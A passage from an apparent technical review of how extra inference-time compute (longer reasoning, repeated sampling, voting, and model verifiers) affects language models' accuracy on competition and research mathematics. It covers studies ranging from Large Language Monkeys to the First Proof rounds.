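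Muennighoff and colleagues saw a similar pattern in s1-32B. Besides forcing its length, they sampled answers repeatedly until one fit within a token limit, which took 655 tries on average when the limit was 3,500 tokens. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, so the same model on the same AIME problems seemed to get worse with length when the researchers selected its answers by length, but better when they made it continue. In one problem they examined, the short answer took the right approach immediately, while the longer one backtracked a lot.

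A wrong answer may be long because the model keeps dropping approaches too early. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises earlier work in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. A model that switches too early might need to spend more tokens on each approach.

### When researchers set the length

Imposing a length avoids these problems because the researcher, rather than the difficulty of the question, decides how long the model reasons. Reviews do not always separate studies that impose a length from studies that don't. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a rise and fall in accuracy as a consistent finding, but it cites both kinds of study.

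In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning length in two ways on the same tasks. Inverse scaling means that performance falls as compute rises. In one, they varied the reasoning budgets of nine models, either by asking for a budget of a given size or by using a model's built-in effort levels. In the other, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On logic puzzles where clues determine who owns what, most models did worse in their longer answers. When the researchers set the budget instead, several models improved as it grew, and most of the rest showed no clear trend.

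Gema and colleagues did find cases where imposed reasoning lowers accuracy. They told models something like "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were, which was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In the longer chains, it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers and trying to use them. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers. Its accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the budget, so much of that fall may be due to bad starts.

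They built these tasks to provoke failure, after finding no inverse scaling on GSM8K and three other standard arithmetic tests. Competition problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so the result is weak evidence that longer reasoning hurts performance on hard mathematics. But it shows that more reasoning can make a capable model worse at a trivial question.

In the most informative study of ordinary competition problems, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut each finished chain of reasoning about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. The problem and the line of reasoning stay the same, so neither difficulty nor a lucky start can explain a change in accuracy along the chain. They tested six open models, including a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 that is almost certainly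 the R1-32B in Zhou and colleagues' study.

On 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, that model scored 24% with no reasoning and 63% with its full chains, which averaged about 11,000 tokens. On average, its accuracy first reached its highest measured level 40% of the way through and had fallen 5.0 percentage points by the end. Across the six models, this drop averaged 4.9 points on AIME and 1.8 points on MATH. Most late steps did not change the accuracy, but among those that did, losses gradually became more common relative to gains.

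Even this loss is partly a statistical illusion. If the true chance of a right answer were 50% all along a chain, and the model gave 16 answers at each of 40 cuts, the best cut would show about 76% on average by luck alone. Comparing it with the end of the chain would suggest a loss of 26 points where none exists. The illusion is smaller when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and it shrinks with more answers per cut. Guan and colleagues tested this by discarding some of their data. Averaged over mathematics, science and programming questions, the measured loss was 11.1 points with four answers per cut and 9.0 with all 16, and it was still falling at 16.

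A user could not recover the whole loss by setting a lower limit, because the best stopping point varies from one chain to the next. Over the same mix of questions, even using the answer key to choose the best single limit for each question would raise accuracy only from about 72% to 76%.

On these problems, R1-32B gains roughly 40 points in the first part of its reasoning and loses at most a few after the peak, so the later tokens are mostly wasted rather than harmful.

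### Tests on the models of 2026

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models from 2026 on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, with ten attempts per problem at each effort level tested. An effort level is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The highest level in the table is "max", except for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, where it is "extra high" because "max" was too expensive to test.

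| Model | Reasoning off | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.0% | – | – | 86.3% | 90.7% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
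| Kimi K3 | – | 65.7% | – | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% | 96.3% | – | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Every model showed diminishing returns, gaining a lot from its first levels of effort and little from the last. Scores fell only twice as effort rose, for Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort and for DeepSeek V4 Flash at its maximum. Both dips could be chance, since the study's 95% confidence intervals overlap in each case. Seven of the eight models did best, or tied for best, at the highest level tested.

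This does not directly retest budget forcing, because developers train their models to work at these effort levels, and a model at high effort can still stop when it has finished. In budget forcing, the model reads "Wait" after it has tried to stop, and the word itself suggests that something is wrong. *Medmarks* (2026) also found that higher effort improved scores overall when it tested OpenAI's older gpt-oss models on medical questions, and it concluded that long wrong answers reflect hard questions.

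Several of the negative findings still come from older models. Ballon and colleagues tested o1-mini and o3-mini, Gema and colleagues used models available by mid-2025, and even Guan and colleagues' study of October 2026 used open models from 2025. Sun and colleagues did not test distracting questions or reasoning forced past its natural end. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a result that the best length for a chain of reasoning shrinks as models get more capable, which suggests that we should not assume a newer model stops improving at the same token count as R1-32B.

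AIME is too close to saturated to reveal much about the strongest models. Even at low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol got only ten of its 300 attempts wrong. Measuring further gains requires harder problems, on which frontier models can now use millions of tokens.

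## What happens when a model makes many separate attempts?

The more separate attempts a model makes at a problem, the more likely at least one is right. On competition problems, this chance keeps rising over thousands of attempts. Picking out the right attempt is harder, and without a reliable verifier, the answer a user receives usually stops improving after about a hundred attempts.

### Coverage on a single problem

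An attempt with success rate p fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Attempts by a fixed model on a fixed prompt can reasonably be treated as independent, because each is made without access to the others. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compared five sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each problem. The model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce.

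If each attempt independently has a chance p = 1% of success, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 1,000 give 99.996%. At first the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Later attempts are mostly wasted, because an earlier one has probably succeeded already. At 20,000 output tokens per attempt, the first 100 attempts use two million tokens and the next 900 use 18 million.

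### Why a whole test improves more slowly

On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, every 69 further attempts halve that chance. A test contains problems with very different success rates, so its average failure rate does not fall exponentially. The table shows coverage for four invented problems.

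| Attempts per problem | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% | 9.5% | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% | 90.8% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts makes the model almost certain to solve one problem and gives it a reasonable chance of solving the next hardest. The average success rate therefore rises by 23 to 25 points each time, close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, although no single problem improves so steadily.

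For a large test, let f(p) be the density of success rates, which describes how common problems with each value of p are. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is

unsolved(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, the problems that remain are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to c·p^(a−1) there, where c and a are positive constants. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, derive the result in a few lines. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting z = kp then gives

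unsolved(k) ≈ c·k^(−a) ∫₀^∞ z^(a−1) e^(−z) dz

The remaining integral does not depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as k^(−a), which is a power law.

The exponent a depends on how many very hard problems there are. If a = 1, success rates are spread evenly near zero, and doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share. If a is smaller, more problems have success rates close to zero, and the unsolved share falls more slowly. With a = 0.3, ten times as many attempts multiply the unsolved share by 10^(−0.3), or about one half. A test with 40% of its problems unsolved after ten attempts would have 20% unsolved after 100, 10% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000. Each halving takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is about ten times for a = 0.3 and 1,024 times for a = 0.1.

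According to earlier work cited by Meir and colleagues, exponents below 1 are more common. For these exponents, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because the hardest problems dominate the average. This matters when dividing a fixed budget among many problems.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires a density of this shape near zero. They checked the theory on records of Pythia, a family of small language models, attempting 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law.

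### The Large Language Monkeys experiment

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) collected the records for *Large Language Monkeys*. They had two of Meta's Llama 3 models make 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 MATH problems. An attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched the answer key.

For the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. The table adds the single-attempt accuracy from Bay and Yearick, and values for 16 and 1,000 attempts from *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026), which reanalysed the same records. The last column shows what coverage would be if every problem had the same success rate.

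| Attempts per problem | Measured coverage | If every problem had p = 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 16 | 66.9% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 82.9% | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

Putting the average success rate into the single-problem formula would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of the first few attempts. Between 16 and 1,000 attempts, the measured figures fit an exponent a of just under 0.4. The unsolved share fell faster after that, but by then only a handful of problems remained unsolved.

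Weak models improved even more. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, raised its coverage on MATH from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of this gain may come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked 10,000 random numbers per problem would reach 99.995% coverage on AIME. MATH answers are more varied, but many are small whole numbers. In *Keep Guessing*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) conjectured that gains in coverage come partly from such common answers, and proposed comparing models with a baseline that simply lists answers.

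Guessing probably explains little of the Llama results on GSM8K. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and found it sound in 96. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 chains of reasoning they read were sound, and three of the other four were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. But this model was much stronger than Pythia-160M and was given easier problems, so we can't tell from this check how much of Pythia's 57% was luck.

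### Problems that more attempts never solve

If p = 0 on some problems, they stay unsolved however many attempts the model makes. If these make up 5% of the problems, coverage approaches 95%, and the unsolved share stops following the power law and levels off at 5%.

The success rate p is rarely exactly zero. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write a correct solution to any problem. But in practice, a p of one in a trillion is no more useful than zero, and the same is true of any p far below one divided by the number of attempts anyone can run.

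Each of the two Llama models failed 10,000 times on two of the 128 MATH problems, but this doesn't prove that p was zero. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a direct test at a smaller scale. The researchers took problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row and had it make 128 new attempts at each. The model solved about 19.5% of these problems.

An apparent floor can also come from errors in the test's answer key. The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, never gave the listed answer to one GSM8K problem in 10,000 attempts, and that answer turned out to be wrong.

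### Forecasting from a few attempts

Making 10,000 attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, especially with models that write long chains of reasoning, so researchers would like to predict coverage from a small sample. They can estimate coverage at k attempts directly if they have made at least k attempts, but they have to forecast it for larger k. For example, if 2 of 100 attempts succeeded, about 19% of the possible groups of ten contain at least one success, and that percentage is the estimated coverage for ten attempts.

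*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that the obvious forecasting method, extending a straight line through the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes, often works badly and can even predict coverage above 100%. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent evidence, and the power law may not hold until k is large. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve, to the problems' success rates. They also made more of their attempts on hard problems, since easy ones provide little information about what remains unsolved at large k. Their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 attempts than those of earlier methods.

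Any such forecast still depends on an assumption about problems the model almost never solves. If the model solves one problem on 0.1% of attempts and another on 0.001%, 16 attempts at each will nearly always produce no successes on either. With 1,000 attempts at each, the model has a 63% chance of solving the easier problem at least once and a 1% chance of solving the harder one. Singh and Singh proved that n attempts per problem generally determine average coverage only up to k = n, and that adding more problems cannot remove this limit.

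They also calculated how much uncertainty remains in practice. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, results from 16 attempts per problem are compatible with anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The full records gave 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrows to 3.1–3.2%. These ranges ignore the sampling error from having only 128 problems, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

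The beta distribution did not reliably predict results far beyond the attempts it was fitted to. Fitted to 64 attempts per problem, it predicted that 4.3% of the MATH problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with about 3.0% estimated from the smoothed records. On GSM8K, it predicted 0.001%, compared with 0.2% from the records. The forecasts are therefore most useful for modest extrapolations, such as from 64 attempts to a few hundred, though running the extra attempts may be practical at that range.

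### From coverage to a delivered answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user usually wants one answer. In 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 of its research-level problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight across both, so coverage rose from 13% with one attempt to 17% with two.

These counts imply that GPT-5 Pro solved four problems both times and another four only once. If all 48 problems had been equally hard for it, two runs with six successes each would on average have shared less than one solved problem and solved about 11 between them. So even this small sample suggests that success rates varied a great deal between problems.

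A user without an answer key would not have benefited from the second run. On the four problems that the model solved only once, the user would have had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Choosing at random would get two of the four right on average, for a total of six, the same as a single run.

The two runs were not quite identical, because Epoch AI did one through OpenAI's web app and the other with its usual testing software. In January 2026, Epoch AI also found issues with two Tier 4 problems that had affected earlier scores, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page. The example is out of date as a measure of ability because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has nearly saturated Tier 4.

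Epoch AI found a wider gap when it pooled many models and runs. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, the best single run had solved 29% of FrontierMath problems, while the pooled runs had together solved 57%. Its later *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored 38%, but on the answers it delivered, so its result would be more useful to someone who couldn't check which answers were correct.

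The gap widens with the number of attempts. On the MATH problems, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing one of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers: the most common answer, the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and the winner of a vote weighted by those ratings. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose by more than 15 points, but the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. After 10,000 attempts, the model had produced the right answer for 126 of the 128 problems, and the best method chose it for about 53.

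Better forecasts of the reward model's ratings would not close this gap. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) showed how to predict the highest rating among many attempts from a small sample, and tested search guided by such predictions on AIME problems. It measured success by the rating itself, but a highly rated answer can still be wrong.

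### Why a majority vote stops improving

Majority voting, or self-consistency, returns the most common answer among the attempts. It needs no verifier and is often much more accurate than a single attempt. In Bay and Yearick's analysis, voting raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 87%.

As the number of attempts grows, the share of attempts that give each answer settles at that answer's probability, so the vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time. If no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote will almost certainly be right, even though most attempts are wrong. But if 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote will be right about 11% of the time with 100 attempts and almost never with 1,000. Coverage is practically 100% in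 both cases.

How soon the vote settles depends on the gap g between the probabilities of the two most common answers. If the model has m possible answers, the chance that k votes fail to return the most common one is at most

(m − 1)·e^(−kg²/2)

as *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves. This is a cautious bound, and the true chance is usually much lower. Because g is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee.

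As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting on a test approaches the share of problems for which the most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick measured this limit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems. One attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 attempts and barely improved after that, while coverage rose to 88% at 256 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so in more than half of voting's successes, the right answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were split.

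The number of right and wrong attempts is not enough to predict how well voting will do. *Which Answers Agree* (2026) gives an example with 12 wrong responses to one question. Voting is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers. To forecast the benefit of voting, researchers have to record each answer as well as whether it was right.

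### Why proofs cannot be put to a vote

Voting counts identical final answers, and a proof has no final answer to count. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common, like the two proofs of the divisor exercise. If a model wrote 100 proofs, each would probably be different and get only one vote.

Grouping proofs by their conclusion doesn't help either. When the task is to prove a given statement, every attempt ends with that statement, so the vote is unanimous even if all the arguments are wrong. For an open question, a majority vote could pick whether a conjecture is true or false, but it would show only which answer the model tends to give. Grouping proofs by method would select the most common approach, which on a hard problem may well be one that looks promising but fails.

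Choosing among proofs therefore requires a verifier that examines each argument. If the verifier accepts every valid proof and rejects every invalid one, the success rate equals coverage, and one correct proof among 10,000 attempts is enough. An unreliable verifier may reject the correct proof or accept one of the 9,999 incorrect ones.

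## Can a model find the errors in its own proofs?

A model can often find errors in its own proofs, particularly when it checks a finished proof in a separate step rather than at the end of the reasoning that produced it. On both Olympiad and research problems, having systems write, criticise and revise proofs in ordinary mathematical language works better than having them make a single attempt. But model verifiers still accept some wrong proofs. On the hardest problems, where correct proofs are rare, accepting even a small fraction of the wrong ones can mean that most accepted proofs are wrong.

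### Why separate checking helps

Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could improve their first answers by reviewing them without outside feedback. The models had difficulty correcting their reasoning, and reviewing sometimes lowered their scores.

Models are much stronger now, but the way developers ask for a check has changed too. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that a model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing if they separated its final output from its reasoning and prompted it carefully. They suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when it has to produce an answer, or that a long chain of reasoning leading to a mistake may make the mistake look well supported to a model that can still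 see the chain. The second explanation would fit the behaviour of gpt-oss-20b, which kept returning to early wrong answers and finding new evidence for them.

### A loop of writing, checking and revising

The system that Feng and colleagues built on this finding is Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics. It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini that explores several ideas in parallel. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, set out its loop as a flowchart:

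1. A generator writes a candidate solution.
2. A verifier reads the candidate and judges it correct, in need of minor fixes, or critically flawed.
3. If the candidate is correct, Aletheia returns it. If it needs minor fixes, a reviser edits it and the verifier reads the new version. If it is critically flawed, the generator starts again.
4. If the verifier has approved nothing after a preset number of attempts, Aletheia reports that it failed.

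The careless draft about divisors would need only minor fixes, since the reviser could add the one missing case and the rest is sound. The verifier would then have to check the proof again, because the repair could contain a mistake. A draft that sorted the numbers by their remainders would have nothing worth repairing, so the generator would start again. The loop therefore combines serial scaling, in which it revises an attempt, with parallel scaling, in which it starts a separate one.

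A loop like this doesn't need a specially trained model. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built one from prompts alone. Their solver must first state whether its solution is complete or partial and, if partial, list what it has rigorously proved. It then sketches the method, with exact statements of the key lemmas, before giving the full argument. This format gives a verifier definite claims to test and allows the model to report that it couldn't finish the proof.

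*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with this pipeline, far more than they did without it. But a loop uses many more tokens than a single attempt, so some of its advantage could come from the extra compute rather than the criticism.

### Training a model to criticise proofs

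Rewarding a model only for correct final answers doesn't teach it to write sound proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model on the quality of the argument instead. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to identify the problems in a proof. Because the verifier may also report problems that don't exist, DeepSeek added a second check, called meta-verification, on whether the reported problems are real. This removed most of the false reports, which could otherwise lead a model to damage a correct proof when revising it.

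DeepSeek then trained the proof-writing model to look for and fix problems in its own work before finishing. As the model improved, its proofs became harder to check, so DeepSeek used more compute on verification. This let it label the difficult proofs without human graders and train the verifier on them. DeepSeek alternated between the two kinds of training, and each made the other more useful. The resulting model performed strongly on competition mathematics.

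Unlike the earlier uses of inference-time compute, this one feeds the results of the extra checking back into training, which improves later models. But if the verifier misses a certain kind of error every time, its labels will not teach it to notice that kind, however much compute goes into producing them.

### Google's curves of proof score against compute

Google DeepMind has published some of the few scaling curves for written proofs. Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think without tools, once per problem at each level of compute, and had human experts grade the results. The problems came from IMO-ProofBench Advanced, which has 30 Olympiad-style problems, and FutureMath Basic, an internal set of PhD-level exercises.

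On the Olympiad problems, the score rose substantially as compute increased by orders of magnitude, then flattened. A newer version of Deep Think, from January 2026, needed only about a hundredth of the compute to match the version that won gold in July 2025. Its score peaked at about 90%, which leaves only about three problems' worth of marks on a 30-problem test, so the plateau may have more to do with the test than with the model.

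The curve for the PhD-level exercises is lower and much less smooth. The January version started at 0%, reached 30% fairly early, fluctuated, and ended at about 38%. Each problem was run only once at each level, so luck probably explains some of the fluctuation. The curve has no clear plateau, but mathematicians who examined the model's work found that mistakes and invented claims limited it on the longer arguments that research requires. Feng and colleagues concluded that scaling inference-time compute alone would not be enough, and turned to building Aletheia.

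| Test | Deep Think's highest score | Aletheia's score | Problems Aletheia answered | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | about 90% | 93% | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| FutureMath Basic | about 38% | about 46% | under 60% | over 82% |

Aletheia beat Deep Think on both tests, both when they used similar amounts of compute and when Deep Think used more. This is the best evidence here that separate checking helps more than spending the same tokens without it. But there is only one data point per test, not a curve, because nobody can set in advance how many times Aletheia will repeat its loop.

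The last two columns may matter more to a working mathematician. On 100 problems like those in FutureMath Basic, Aletheia would return fewer than 60 solutions, and fewer than 11 of those would be wrong. A system that answered everything with 38% accuracy would return 62 wrong solutions. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if they could trust more of its answers, because checking takes experts' time.

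### How many accepted proofs are right?

Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 200 are correct and 9,800 are wrong. The verifier accepts 180 of the correct ones and 490 of the wrong ones, so only 27% of the accepted proofs are correct. If it accepted 0.1% of wrong proofs instead, it would accept about ten of them, and 95% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

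In general, if p is the per-attempt success rate, a the chance that the verifier accepts a right proof and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then

share of accepted proofs that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The share of accepted proofs that are right does not depend on the number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts instead of 10,000, the verifier accepts 1,800 right proofs and 4,900 wrong ones, so the share is still 27%. More attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. A system that stops at the first accepted proof will almost always have one within 100 attempts, but that proof will be wrong 73% of the time.

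*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) argues that a model can't simply keep trying until it succeeds, because tests of computer code and model judges both accept some wrong solutions. The hope that repeated attempts would be enough came partly from the steady growth of coverage in the Large Language Monkeys experiment, but coverage assumes a perfect verifier.

The problem is worst where extra attempts are most needed. The table holds a at 90% and shows the share of accepted proofs that are correct.

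| Per-attempt success rate | 5% of wrong proofs accepted | 1% accepted | 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 27% | 65% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

A verifier that is good enough for a problem the model solves one time in five is almost useless for a problem it solves one time in a thousand. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, every proof the verifier accepts is wrong.

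Revision can help by raising the success rate, p. If it raised p from 2% to 20%, the share of accepted proofs that are right would rise from 27% to 82% with the same verifier. But a reviser who sees the verifier's objections may reword the proof until the objections stop, without fixing the error. This would also raise b, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong proof.

Checking each proof more than once can lower b. If two checks were independent and a proof had to pass both, the verifier with a 5% false acceptance rate would accept 0.25% of wrong proofs, and 87% of the accepted proofs would be right. But the verifier may miss certain errors on every check. If these occur in 1% of wrong proofs, repeated checks cannot bring b below 1%, and the share of accepted proofs that are right cannot get much above 65%.

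Taking a majority vote among several judges can even raise the chance of accepting a wrong proof. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong proof, a majority of 101 judges will accept it about 98% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that this can happen when judges share blind spots. It also reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed check more often, so anyone who replaces the model that writes the proofs should measure the verifier's error rates again.

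### How good are model verifiers?

*QED* (2026) reports an encouraging test, on 18 research projects, of an open-source system with separate models for writing and verifying proofs. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in both roles, the system produced 214 candidate proofs. The verifier accepted 17, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 acceptances.

With so few accepted proofs, this result is compatible with a long-run error rate of up to about 16% among the proofs the verifier accepts. But it does suggest that the verifier is far better than the one in the first calculation. If most of the other 197 candidates were wrong, a verifier that accepted 5% of wrong proofs should have accepted about ten of them. Confirming a rate as low as 0.1% would take thousands of wrong proofs, far more than this sample contains.

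Such collections hardly exist for research mathematics, because an expert must grade each proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces a test with expert-graded research proofs, but it contains only 16, 13 flawed and three correct. A verifier that accepts 20% of flawed proofs in general could still reject all 13 by chance.

Other evidence suggests that models grade proofs leniently. *QEDBench* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, found that model judges consistently gave higher scores than human experts. Similarly, the weaker models in Hard2Verify approved nearly every step.

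Verifiers catch some confident mistakes. In a run described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed to have solved a problem with the answer 3/5 and dismissed a known bound of 2/3 as too weak. Both claims were wrong. A second Gemini model found fatal flaws in the argument, and a GPT model also rejected it. The third verifier, a Claude model, never read the proof because of a software error, but the system recorded the error as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. Treating errors as rejections is cautious, but it will also discard some correct proofs, and it overstates how much the verifiers agree.

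### First Proof: experts check the proofs

First Proof is the clearest public test of whether these proofs are correct. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. The project has run three rounds, all in 2026.

The organisers of *First Proof* (2026) meant the February round as an experiment to help them design a proper benchmark. They released ten problems, gave anyone a week to attempt them, and did not formally grade the attempts. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten without human help, according to a majority of the experts consulted on each problem. The experts disagreed about one of the six, problem 8.

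OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems, written by an internal model that was still in training. It considered at least five of them very likely correct (OpenAI, 2026, *Our First Proof submissions*). It had also believed its proof for problem 2 until the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians convinced it otherwise. OpenAI's staff sometimes told the model to retry promising strategies and, for some problems, chose the best of several attempts, so its result is not directly comparable with Aletheia's. The two lists of likely successes share only three problems but together cover eight. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told the Washington Post that AI had solved roughly six to eight (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*).

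The range is wide because the proofs were hard to judge. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of them nearly impossible to vet. For example, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes one of Aletheia's two solutions to problem 7 as containing a well-hidden fatal error about multiplicity. GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting it precisely, partly because counterexamples are scarce online. A model checking the proof could easily object instead to its assumption that certain groups are linear, which specialists accept in this setting. It would then reject the proof for the wrong reason, and a reviser who acted on that objection would leave the real error in place.

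### The refereed rounds

For the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves. They chose ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages, after checking that several leading models could not solve them within 30 minutes. Each system had one uninterrupted run of up to 24 hours, with no limit on tokens. Thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions much as they would for a journal, with at least two experts per solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it and that the fix would not need checking.

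The four systems submitted 39 solutions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one that passed. One system found a correct proof for a problem about random partial differential equations, using a new approach that impressed the referees. None of the systems made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was given a single prompt, with an instruction not to stop until it had a complete proof. The other three entries were harnesses, which are programs that call models many times to split up a problem, try approaches and check the work. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's underlying model for most of its work and Google and Anthropic models for some of it.

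The third round, in October, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and tested five systems. The table shows results for the single OpenAI models and two of the harnesses. The second-batch scores follow from First Proof's (2026) announcement that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems in the third. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) put the best second-batch score at six or seven.

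| Batch | System | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Second | ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | $3,186 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| Third | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| Third | Humanize, using the open-weight Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

In both rounds, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than the single model. Each extra problem cost about $1,500 in the second round and $900 in the third, while the single model averaged $23 and then $5 per solved problem. In the second round, ProofCouncil wrote about 40 times as many output tokens as the single model. Luck could explain a two-problem lead in one round but is less likely to explain it in both. The lead can't be attributed to self-criticism alone, because ProofCouncil also uses models from other companies, which may catch errors that OpenAI's models miss.

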